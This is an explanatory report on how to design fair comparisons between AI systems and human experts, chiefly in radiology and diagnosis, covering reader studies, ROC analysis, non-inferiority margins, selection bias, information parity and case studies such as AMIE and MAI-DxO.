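# Designing fair head-to-head comparisons between AI systems and human experts

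## What an AI-versus-expert comparison measures

In a head-to-head comparison, investigators give an AI system and human experts the same task and score their answers against the correct ones. The task is most often medical, typically diagnosing a few hundred scans or patient records. Claims that an AI system is expert-level or superhuman usually rest on such studies. Researchers in diagnostic radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, have refined the method for decades and supplied most of its vocabulary.

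A study comparing an AI system with human experts is meant to determine whether the system would do better than experts of a specified kind on cases of a specified kind. The experts and cases in the study are only a sample. For example, investigators might test five radiologists on 200 old mammograms to predict how the system would compare with the radiologists who would otherwise see next year's patients. Whether the study can support that prediction depends on what information each side gets, which cases and experts the investigators choose, and how many of each.

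A radiologist at work usually knows why the patient came in and can look at earlier scans. In a study, the same radiologist often sees only the image, as Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI, point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023). This restriction takes no information away from an AI system that uses only the image as input.

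The choice of cases can also change the result. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations that the European Society of Breast Imaging issued in 2025, AI beat radiologists on mammograms in laboratory studies, by 0.87 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But AI did only about as well as radiologists when it was compared with the decisions they had made in routine screening of consecutive patients. Cases and working conditions both differ between the two settings, so it is hard to say which accounts for the change. The choice of experts matters too. The same recommendations describe an early mammography system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, but it would not have won against a group drawn only from the other 39%. The number of cases and experts also matters, because some cases are much harder than others and experts disagree with one another. With only a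 handful of either, one side can come out ahead by luck.

### Readers, cases and the right answer

Radiologists call an expert in such a study a reader and each item the expert judges a case. A case may be a scan, a patient record or, outside medicine, a task. Petrick and colleagues define a reader study as one in which readers interpret images for a specified clinical purpose and record an objective judgment, such as a rating of how likely disease is. They contrast this with a questionnaire on whether clinicians like a product, whose answers may have little to do with how well the clinicians diagnose.

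A comparison also needs a way to settle the right answer for every case, called the reference standard. This can be a biopsy, a year or two of follow-up, or the agreed opinion of a panel of experts. Neither the AI nor the experts being tested see its result before answering.

The best design is paired, meaning that the AI system and every reader judge the same cases. If the AI and the readers judged scans from different hospitals, a gap in their scores might only mean that one set of scans was easier. When they share cases, both face the same blurred images and tiny tumors, and the difference between their scores is much less noisy. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies that make detection software for radiology, calls a design "fully crossed" when all readers independently read all the cases, and rates it the most statistically powerful design for a given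 number of cases.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) works through a typical example. Five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in 114 patients, 45 of whom had one. Each patient had two kinds of MRI scan, and every radiologist rated both from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection). An AI study could replace one kind of scan with an AI system that rates the same patients on the other. Each patient would then have six ratings, five from radiologists and one from the AI, to compare with the correct diagnosis.

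### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

A made-up example shows how to score those columns. Suppose one reader rates 100 scans from 1 (surely healthy) to 5 (surely diseased), and the reference standard shows disease in 20 of them.

| Rating | Diseased cases | Healthy cases | Sensitivity if this rating or higher counts as positive | Specificity at the same cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 97.5% |
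| 4 | 5 | 6 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 100% | 0% |
| Total | 20 | 80 | | |

To turn ratings into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the rating at which a patient comes back for more tests. With the threshold at 4, the reader flags 15 of the 20 diseased cases, which gives a sensitivity of 75% (the share of diseased cases that a judge calls positive). The reader clears 72 of the 80 healthy cases, which gives a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy cases that a judge calls negative).

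If the threshold drops to 3, the reader catches three more diseased patients and raises 16 more false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Each such pair of values is an operating point. The reader has become more willing to raise an alarm, but their ability to tell sick from healthy has not changed.

The most common mistake in AI headlines is to treat a difference in threshold as a difference in skill. "The AI found 90% of cancers and the doctors found 75%" could be true even if both were equally skilled and only their thresholds differed. Developers choose the AI's threshold, and their methods vary. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* contrasts two early, much-cited comparisons. One team set the AI to match the average specificity of single radiologists across several countries.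 The other chose thresholds on British data, depending on which group of radiologists the AI was being compared with, and then applied them to American scans.

The proportion of correct answers does not solve this problem. At a threshold of 4, the reader is right on 87 of 100 cases, but a judge who called everyone healthy would be right on 80.

A better way is to look at all the thresholds at once. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) for every threshold in the table and joins the points. Strict thresholds sit at the lower left and lenient ones at the upper right. A judge whose curve comes closer to the upper left corner separates sick from healthy people better at any threshold.

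The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this in a single number, the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher rating than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The diseased case has the higher rating in 1,340 of them and ties in 154, so the AUC is (1,340 + 77) / 1,600, or about 0.89. In the MRI example, the radiologists averaged 0.941 on one kind of scan and 0.897 on the other. Hillis and Schartz give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from just below zero to 0.088, so five readers and 114 cases were not quite enough to rule out chance.

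AUC avoids the need to choose a threshold, but clinical decisions are made at a particular one. An AI system can have a larger AUC than radiologists and still do worse at the threshold a hospital would use. For this reason, the FDA recommends including an ROC measure in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it. The agency also wants those two figures to come from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than from ratings later converted to yes or no. A reader can make the decision first and then immediately give a rating consistent with it.

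Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease, which is 20% in the table. Changing prevalence alone does not affect sensitivity, specificity or AUC, because they are calculated from diseased and healthy cases separately. It does change the share of alarms that are real. With a threshold of 4, 15 of the reader's 23 alarms in the table are real. If the same reader screened 10,000 people of whom 100 were ill, 75 of 1,065 alarms would be real. Readers may also behave differently when disease is common, a complication that depends on how investigators choose cases.

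### Three designs that answer different questions

Journalists, and sometimes researchers, confuse three kinds of study: those that compare AI alone with experts, those that compare experts using AI with experts working without it, and trials that track patient outcomes.

In a stand-alone comparison, investigators score the AI system's own output, with nobody using the system. This shows whether it can do the task as well as experts can. The AI's half of the work is mostly computation and can easily cover thousands of cases, so the experts' half limits the size of the study. Results vary a great deal with the setting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, gives a pooled stand-alone AUC of about 0.89 for mammography AI, but the range to expect in a new program runs from 0.73, which would be poor for a radiologist, to 0.96, which would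 be outstanding.

Comparing experts who use AI with experts who don't measures how the AI affects the experts' performance, not how well it performs alone. The same people typically read the same cases under both conditions, often some weeks apart so that they forget the scans. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 such studies. Across the 23 that they could pool, sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity from 82% to 87%. The studies were small, with a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 cases, and on average about half of the cases had cancer. The reviewers also had concerns about bias in half of the studies.

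Zhao and colleagues use the term multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study only for this with-and-without design, and they excluded studies that compared AI with clinicians. Others use it for any study in which several readers judge many cases and the analysis accounts for chance variation in both. McKinney (2022), in *Comparing human and AI performance in medical machine learning*, released software that applies the same MRMC method whether the comparison is between a stand-alone algorithm and a panel of readers or between readers with and without help. The label is therefore not enough to identify which question a study addressed.

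Trials of patient outcomes follow people after the diagnosis. The best-known is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for physicians, reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under ordinary screening, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, a sign of what screening had missed, were no more frequent with AI support (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it did not compare AI with radiologists, since radiologists read the mammograms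 in both groups. It provides strong evidence for this way of organizing the work, but little evidence about whether AI or radiologists judge mammograms better.

The designs can also produce contradictory results. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models or better-trained users might close the gap between assisted physicians and the model alone. But anyone who had seen only the stand-alone score would have predicted that access to the model would help physicians a lot. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude from a modest gain among assisted physicians that the model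 itself performs only modestly.

The rest of this report covers comparisons between stand-alone AI and experts, and discusses the other two designs only where their methods or findings are relevant.

### Where the reader study came from

The reader study began as a way to compare X-ray equipment. After the Second World War, the US Veterans Administration had many chest films to take and wanted to know which kind was best for finding tuberculosis. Investigators X-rayed about 1,200 people at one of its institutions in four ways, and five expert readers interpreted all the films independently. Their readings were inconsistent, a problem Jacob Yerushalmy described in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947). On the standard large film, one reader found signs of tuberculosis in 56 of 1,256 films and another in 100. When one of them read the set twice, his first reading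 missed 22% of the films he called positive on the second.

Variation among readers obscured any differences between the films. When Yerushalmy used one reader's judgment as the reference standard, the three cheaper films seemed to miss between 24% and 30% of cases. He then counted as positive only the 61 cases that at least three of the five readers had flagged on the standard film, and counted a case as missed only if a majority of readers missed it. By this measure, the three films each missed 10%. His paper already included sensitivity, specificity, paired cases and several readers, and raised the problem that the correct answer may depend on the opinions of the people being tested.

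Follow-up work by the radiologist Henry Garland in 1949 confirmed the problem. Readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%, according to the historian Flora Lysen's *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023). Other doctors disagreed just as readily over heart tracings and blood counts, but radiology could measure its errors more precisely because an X-ray film is a permanent record that any number of people can judge again. Lee Lusted, a radiologist with a background in radar who had been a volunteer reader in these early studies, brought ROC analysis into the field in 1971.

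When AI developers began making these comparisons, hospitals already held archives of digital images, many with a known outcome. The scoring method was standard, and decades of studies had measured human error. Lysen argues that the image of the fallible radiologist, which dates from these studies, also made it easier to promise that machines would do better.

This inherited design causes a problem, though. Yerushalmy used readers to compare films, so any odd working conditions affected every film alike. The same goes for most studies of readers with and without AI. Petrick and colleagues, for example, defend showing readers only the images because the aim is to isolate the effect of the software, not to measure how well clinicians perform in the real world. When the AI system is the opponent, clinicians' performance is half of the result, so a restriction that used to affect both sides equally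 now affects only the clinicians.

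## Defining the claim and choosing the experts

A claim that an AI outperforms clinicians depends on the clinicians' skill and working conditions. "The AI outperforms doctors" leaves open which doctors, on which cases and by how much. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024) criticizes many such claims for lacking specificity and context. A more useful claim would be "on mammograms from a national screening program, the system has a higher AUC than the average radiologist who reads at least 5,000 a year". Investigators should write the claim down before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to define the comparison group afterward as whichever one the AI beat.

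### Which humans the AI has to beat

Comparisons usually test an AI against the average expert. A win means that the AI would do better, on average, than an expert picked at random from the same population. It is only weak evidence about how the AI compares with good experts, because experts vary a great deal. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarizes a study of 123 US radiologists reading mammograms of women who had a sign or symptom of breast cancer. The radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Some of that range is noise. According to *Radiologists vary in how accurately they interpret diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary of the same study, the median comes from only 54 of the radiologists, with a minimum of ten mammograms each. Even so, an AI that matched the median would probably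 be better for the weakest radiologists' patients and worse for the strongest radiologists' patients.

"Superhuman" suggests a win over the best expert. Some comparisons aim that high, such as *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at designing AI experiments and uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. Beating the best of a strong group is impressive, but the result applies only to the people who took part, and a few dozen cases don't reliably show who the best one is. An AI that loses to the best expert can still be useful, since in fields like medicine most patients never see that expert.

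A panel is harder to beat than its individual members. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Real experts tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the gain is usually smaller, but an AI with 85% accuracy could still beat every member and lose to the vote. Reports often use "panel" loosely. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes MIRA, an AI agent that works inside electronic health records, as nearly 88% accurate against 78% for "a panel of physicians". MIRA was compared with ten physicians, and an average of ten separate scores is not the same as the accuracy of one joint verdict.

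The last option is usual practice, meaning whatever hospitals do now, which may already be a team effort. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers a Dutch program in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Beating one radiologist would not have shown that an AI could replace that service. A win over usual practice is the most relevant result for a hospital manager, but it depends on circumstances as well as skill. If the AI wins because the radiologists are overworked, hiring another radiologist might close the gap.

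Some claims don't require a comparison with experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how close AI comes to general human ability, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That is a sensible baseline for "human-level" ability, but a system could easily pass it and still perform poorly at specialist work such as radiology.

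Breadth of knowledge complicates the choice of experts. A language model's training text covers every medical specialty, while a doctor has trained in one or two. Microsoft's studies of its diagnostic system, for example, compared it with generalist physicians. This is fair if the AI would do a generalist's job, which requires breadth because patients with unexplained symptoms usually see a generalist first. But a generalist can refer hard cases to a cardiologist or a neurologist, and a hospital team has breadth too. Beating a lone generalist therefore shows that the AI knows more than one person can, but doesn't show whether it would beat a hospital team.

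Testing against a whole medical team is expensive, and teams order tests and take days over a difficult patient. A cheaper compromise is to send each case to a specialist in the relevant field. That specialist would be a stronger expert than the doctor a patient would see at a real first appointment, so investigators would ideally include both generalists and matched specialists and report their results separately.

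### Superior, equivalent or not much worse

A claim also needs a direction. A superiority claim holds that the AI is better than the experts. An equivalence claim holds that the two differ by no more than a stated amount in either direction. A non-inferiority claim holds only that the AI is not worse by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. A non-inferiority claim may be all a hospital needs if the AI is much cheaper or faster.

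The confidence interval for the difference between the two sides decides which of these claims a study supports. Suppose the margin is five percentage points of accuracy:

| 95% confidence interval for AI minus experts | What the study supports |
|---|---|
| +2 to +8 points | Superiority |
| −3 to +4 points | Equivalence, and so non-inferiority |
| −4 to +10 points | Non-inferiority only |
| −4 to −1 points | Equivalence, although the AI is measurably worse |
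| −14 to +8 points | None of the three |

Researchers often describe the last row as "no significant difference", and readers take that to mean parity, but the result is inconclusive. If an AI gets 35 of 50 cases right and an expert gets 40 of another 50, the AI is ten percentage points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points worse to 7 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the AI could still be far worse. Small studies are the most likely to find no significant difference, so treating that result as parity rewards investigators for collecting too little data.

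The fourth row looks odd but is correct. With enough cases, a study can show both that the AI is slightly worse and that the difference is smaller than the margin. Whether that is acceptable depends on the margin.

A good non-inferiority margin is based on the consequences for patients. About seven women in 1,000 have breast cancer at screening, so a program that screens 10,000 women would expect about 70 cancers. A margin of five percentage points of sensitivity accepts up to three or four more missed cancers than radiologists would miss. Someone has to argue that faster reading or fewer false alarms would justify those misses. In drug trials, statisticians also keep the margin well below the known benefit of the existing treatment, so that a "non-inferior" drug cannot be as bad as no treatment. Similarly, a margin for comparing AI with experts is too wide if an obviously weaker alternative,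 such as a trainee, would also pass. Investigators have to fix the margin before they see the data, because almost any result is non-inferior with a large enough margin.

Sloppy work can also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because it usually makes a real difference harder to detect, which would hurt a superiority claim. For example, an AI can pass more easily if the experts are tired and working on a confusing screen.

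The best-known early example in mammography is Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), who ran a commercial AI system on 2,652 exams from nine earlier reader studies and compared it with the 101 radiologists who had read them. The AI's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814, with a confidence interval for the difference of −0.003 to 0.055. The lower bound was well above the non-inferiority margin of −0.05, so the AI was non-inferior to the average radiologist. The interval included zero, so the study did not show that the AI was superior.

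The AI's AUC was higher than those of 62 of the 101 radiologists, but that count is uncertain. The radiologists read an average of about 280 of the exams each, which leaves an individual AUC uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way, so many of those with AUCs near the AI's could have ranked on the other side of it by chance.

### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose ten experts each have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would get four in five right over thousands of cases. Each judges 50 cases. Luck alone scatters their scores around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore 80 + 1.54 × 5.7, or about 89%. (The bell curve is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 88.3%.)

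All ten experts in this group are equally accurate, but one appears much better by chance. An AI with a true accuracy of 85%, higher than that of any of the experts, would on average score below the top-scoring expert.

The calculation assumes that the experts' luck is independent, as it would be if each judged different cases. If they judge the same cases, they all face the same difficult ones, so their scores rise and fall together and one expert is less likely to score well above the rest. If the shared cases account for half of the variance in scores, the expected best score drops to about 86%. Using more cases also lowers the expected best score, to about 83% with 500 different cases each.

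Developers can benefit from the same effect. Suppose they try 20 combinations of prompts and settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and report the one that scores highest on the 50 test cases. If the scores were independent, the winner would be expected to score about 90%. The real figure would be lower because the configurations share the cases and often the underlying model. Even so, a lead of five or six points over the experts' average of 80% could come from selection alone. A similar problem arises when researchers test a dozen AI models against one group of doctors and the headline names the model that came first.

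For both people and machines, the remedy is to select on one set of cases and measure on another. The star expert and the winning prompt each have an expected score of 80% again on 50 new cases. Developers should therefore fix the whole configuration, including the threshold, before the test cases are released. A study that reports the best human score should also explain why. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants and for a justification whenever the human summary is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

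Experts differ in skill, so the best observed score normally reflects both skill and luck, and only testing the experts on new cases can separate the two.

### Recruiting the experts

The experts' specialism matters a lot. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) tested 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms and seven who did not on the same 200 mammograms. Both groups found about 85% of the cancers, but the routine readers correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women, while the others cleared only 56%. An AI with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 60% would have lost to the first group and beaten the second, though either group could be described simply as "radiologists". The choice of experts compared with MIRA raises a similar question. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*,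 a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists them as specialists in internal medicine, radiology and blood cancer, although the cases simulated an emergency department.

The evidence on experience is less consistent. AuntMinnie's *Volume trumps experience when reading mammograms* describes a study in which the number of cases a radiologist read per year mattered more than years in practice. But in the study of 123 radiologists, the number of mammograms read in the previous year made no difference, while years of experience, a focus on breast imaging and a post at an academic hospital did. A conference abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) reports that both volume and years in the role mattered in a test of 22 British radiographers trained to read mammograms. The studies used different cases and different kinds of readers, so it's hard to say which is right. Job titles and years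 of service don't guarantee skill, so investigators can report all of these characteristics and, if the claim is about strong experts, set a qualifying test on separate cases.

People also need practice with the task. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers new to breast MRI trained for a day on a shortened version of the scan. They were still improving while they read the test cases, even though nobody told them which answers were right. Readers who already knew breast MRI did not improve. If the first cases count toward the score, the study partly measures how quickly people learn the software. Giving people practice cases that don't count toward the score, until their performance levels off, avoids this.

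Pay and time limits should fit the claim. A flat fee per case encourages experts to rush but has no effect on the AI system. Hourly pay with a bonus for accuracy encourages care closer to what a doctor takes when a patient depends on the answer. Experts should have about as much time as they get at work if the claim is about routine practice, and as much as they want if it is about what they are capable of. Fatigue is harder to manage. In the British radiographers' test, sensitivity varied with the length of the reading session. Short sessions help, and giving each reader the cases in a different random order prevents the same cases from always coming last, when readers are tired.

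### The laboratory effect

Even the right experts may not perform in a study as they do at work. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by David Gur and colleagues, tested this. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had personally interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them, in a laboratory session with far more cancers than usual. The investigators compared their recommendations with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (P = .035), and they differed less from one another there (P < .01).

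If this holds generally, an AI that ties with radiologists in a laboratory might lose to the same radiologists at work, and investigators who plan a study from laboratory data would overestimate how much experts disagree.

Unlike previous studies, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found little difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 of their own past cases. Some did so at their usual workplace and others in a laboratory set up like a clinic. Agreement with the original clinical reports was 0.72 at the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A separate group who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77, so there was not much room for the setting to make a difference. Agreement fell to 0.69 without the patients' earlier images. Soh and colleagues suggest that previous studies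 favored the clinic partly because radiologists had extra images or detection software there but not in the test.

Their readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, the reverse of Gur's result. The choice of cases may explain some of this. The investigators wanted each set to contain ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, but they could not find enough missed cancers for five of the ten sets. In a full set, this fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%, far below what radiologists normally achieve, so a second reading was likely to look better in any setting. Scores chosen for being low tend to improve when measured again, which is the best-of-many effect in reverse.

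Where experts read the cases probably matters little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 335 Australian radiologists who read test sets either at workshops or at their own clinics, and found no significant difference in performance. With 562 readings, this result is more informative than a nonsignificant result from a small study, but it does not establish equivalence. Missing information and an unnatural mix of cases are more plausible causes of a laboratory effect. Investigators can supply the missing information. To avoid the unnatural mix, they can compare the AI with decisions experts made in practice, though this gives them less control over the conditions.

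### The AMIE consultations

The same problems appear in a series of studies of AMIE, a Google system based on a language model that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In the original study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), actors played the patients in 159 scenarios. Each patient chatted once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. The physicians had a median of seven years' experience after their training. After each chat, which lasted up to 20 minutes, AMIE or the physician submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

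AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the physicians, and in its top three in 90%, compared with 76%. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 quality measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

The main objection is that doctors don't normally examine patients by live text chat, where they can't see or hear them. The physicians had two pilot sessions with the interface, but Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this was not formal training, which might have improved their performance. AMIE, by contrast, had trained on simulated text consultations, with 11,686 new ones in each round. Its answers were also longer and more structured, which may have made them seem more caring.

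One experiment in the study addresses part of this objection. The researchers asked AMIE for diagnoses based on the transcripts of the physicians' chats. It did about as well as it had with its own chats, and better than the physicians had. So the physicians had asked the right questions, and the gap came from how each side interpreted the answers. But the physicians had to interpret them while typing to a patient under a time limit, whereas AMIE could work from a finished transcript. Giving the transcripts to a second group of physicians, with time to think, would be a better test of medical reasoning.

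The choice of opponents also limits the claim. The study's 33 specialists in the relevant fields served as judges and did not see patients, so the result supports "better than a primary care physician over text chat" but not the much broader claim "better than doctors".

Two follow-ups published in 2026 kept the text chat. In the first, released as the preprint *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patients in 105 scenarios could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 80% of scenarios, compared with 68% for the 19 primary care physicians. The second, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), followed patients over several visits in 100 scenarios and compared treatment plans from AMIE and 21 physicians. Specialists judged 95%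 of AMIE's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans.

The abstract of this second paper calls AMIE "non-inferior" in its reasoning about treatment, but the statistics section of the 2025 preprint describes only tests for a difference and gives no margin. AMIE was a few points behind on some measures. At the second visit, it avoided inappropriate tests in 79% of scenarios and the physicians did so in 83%, which was not a significant difference. If the two sides' results were unrelated, the interval for the difference would run from about 15 points worse to 7 points better. Pairing the scenarios might narrow that interval, but without a margin there is nothing to compare it with. The preprint also adjusted its P values for the large number of tests. This guards against false claims of superiority, but it makes "no significant difference" more common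 and so makes it easier to claim non-inferiority on that basis. In the original study, Tu and colleagues also called AMIE non-inferior on the measures where they found no significant difference, one of which had ratings for only 46 consultations. None of this undermines the large differences in AMIE's favor, which don't depend on a margin.

The third follow-up used real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 people chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Physicians then rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and from the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses (P = 0.6) or for the appropriateness or safety of the plans, but the clinicians'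 plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective.

AMIE's lead over physicians in the simulations did not appear here. The study was not designed to show that doctors catch up once they can work normally, and it does not establish parity either, because it set no margin for diagnostic quality. It also used a newer version of AMIE, and its primary aims were safety and feasibility. The clinicians were a mixed group: of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with senior physicians, 26 with doctors in training and 12 with nurse practitioners. Most importantly, the clinic sent the clinicians AMIE's chat transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. Of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, 16 reported no chance to read it. In many cases, then, AMIE was compared with clinicians who had already seen its answer.

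## Giving both sides the same information

The Boston clinic study of AMIE lacked information parity, meaning that neither side has task-relevant information or resources that investigators deny the other. The clinicians could read AMIE's diagnoses, but AMIE did not see theirs. In other studies, the AI often has the advantage because investigators take away something that doctors normally use.

| What differs | How it happens | Who usually gains |
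|---|---|---|
| Patient history | Experts see a scan without the symptoms or the reason for it | An AI that only processes the scan |
| Earlier images | The test set contains only the latest scan | An AI that doesn't compare scans over time |
| Contact with the patient | Experts work from a written record or a text chat | The AI |
| Reference works and search | Experts work from memory | The AI |
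| Image quality | One side gets original files and the other gets compressed copies | The side with the originals |
| Time | Experts have a deadline or a pile of cases to finish | The AI |
| Number of questions | Investigators cap the length of a conversation | The side that needs fewer questions |
| Cases met in training | The AI's training data include the case and its answer | The AI |

A comparison has parity when investigators offer both sides the same information, even if one side can't use all of it. If an AI system can only process images, giving radiologists the patient's history preserves parity, because the system would have the same limitation in a hospital. Withholding the history from everyone also preserves parity, even though it disadvantages only the radiologists. A study can therefore meet the definition and still be a poor guide to practice. What investigators should provide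 depends on the claim they want to make.

### Three ways to set the inputs

The simplest design gives both sides identical inputs. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the study of the records-based agent MIRA, the ten physicians worked on patient cases under the same conditions as the AI. This design supports claims about judgment, such as that the AI reaches the right answer more often than these experts when given the same information. It is cheap, because investigators prepare each case once and can use old records, and the result is easy to interpret, because neither side can win by knowing more about the patient. But the comparison may be unrealistic. If the shared inputs leave out something that doctors rely on, the results are weak evidence of how the AI would compare with doctors at work.

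Alternatively, each side can have the information it would have in practice. A radiologist gets earlier scans, the referral note and the chance to ask a colleague, and the AI gets whatever the hospital's software would send it. This design often gives the two sides different information on purpose. It supports a claim about replacement, such as "this hospital would make fewer errors if the AI read these scans". But if the AI loses, investigators can't tell whether it lacked skill or information. The design is also slow and expensive, because old records rarely capture everything a doctor knew at the time and investigators may have to collect new cases as patients arrive. Normal practice also changes. Some doctors now consult language models at work, and a study that allows this compares the AI with doctors who are using another AI.

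The third option is a factorial design, in which investigators vary the information as well as the judge. Here is a made-up example with accuracy as the score:

| | Scan only | Scan, history and earlier images |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 85% | 86% |
| Radiologists | 78% | 85% |

The AI leads by seven percentage points with the scan alone and by one with all the information. The extra information raises the radiologists' score by seven points and the AI's by one, so most of the AI's first lead came from the missing history. A study that gave both sides only the scan would have made the AI look superior, and testing only with all the information would have shown a near-tie without explaining it.

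A factorial design supports claims about why one side is ahead, but it requires far more work from the experts. The radiologists have to read the cases twice, some weeks apart, or split into two groups. The change in the gap also depends on four averages, while a single gap depends on two. If all four are independent and equally uncertain, measuring the change as precisely as a simple study measures one gap takes about four times as many expert readings, because each of the two conditions needs twice as many. Using the same readers and cases in both conditions reduces the number. Varying the information for only one side also reduces it, and is reasonable when the doubt is about the experts' working conditions.

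### MAI-DxO and the closed-book physicians

Microsoft has tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against physicians under two sets of rules. The first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), which built a test from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only what the diagnostician specifically requests.

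If someone orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. The researchers first tried the reply "Not Available", but it showed that the test did not lead to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. It was compared with 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians questioned the same Gatekeeper through a text chat and made 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases. On average, they were right 19.9% of the time, and the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model,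 scored 80% in a low-cost setting and 85.5% in its most accurate setting, which combined the work of several panels.

The AI's scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' cover only 56 of them. This mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. The number of tests doesn't explain it either. The most accurate setting cost an estimated $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians, but the low-cost setting cost about $2,400.

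In the more disputed rule, Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use external resources, including search engines, language models and other online sources of medical information. Their main reason was that the original cases are online, so a physician could have looked up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries that might contain hints, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, not that of AI tools.

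Neither the AI nor the doctors could search, but a language model loses much less by working from memory than a family doctor who would normally look up a rare disease. One could argue that the rule is still fair because knowledge is part of skill, and nobody asks a well-read doctor to forget what they have read. That argument holds if the claim is about what the AI knows. If the claim is that patients would get better diagnoses, the comparison should let doctors use the references they would normally consult.

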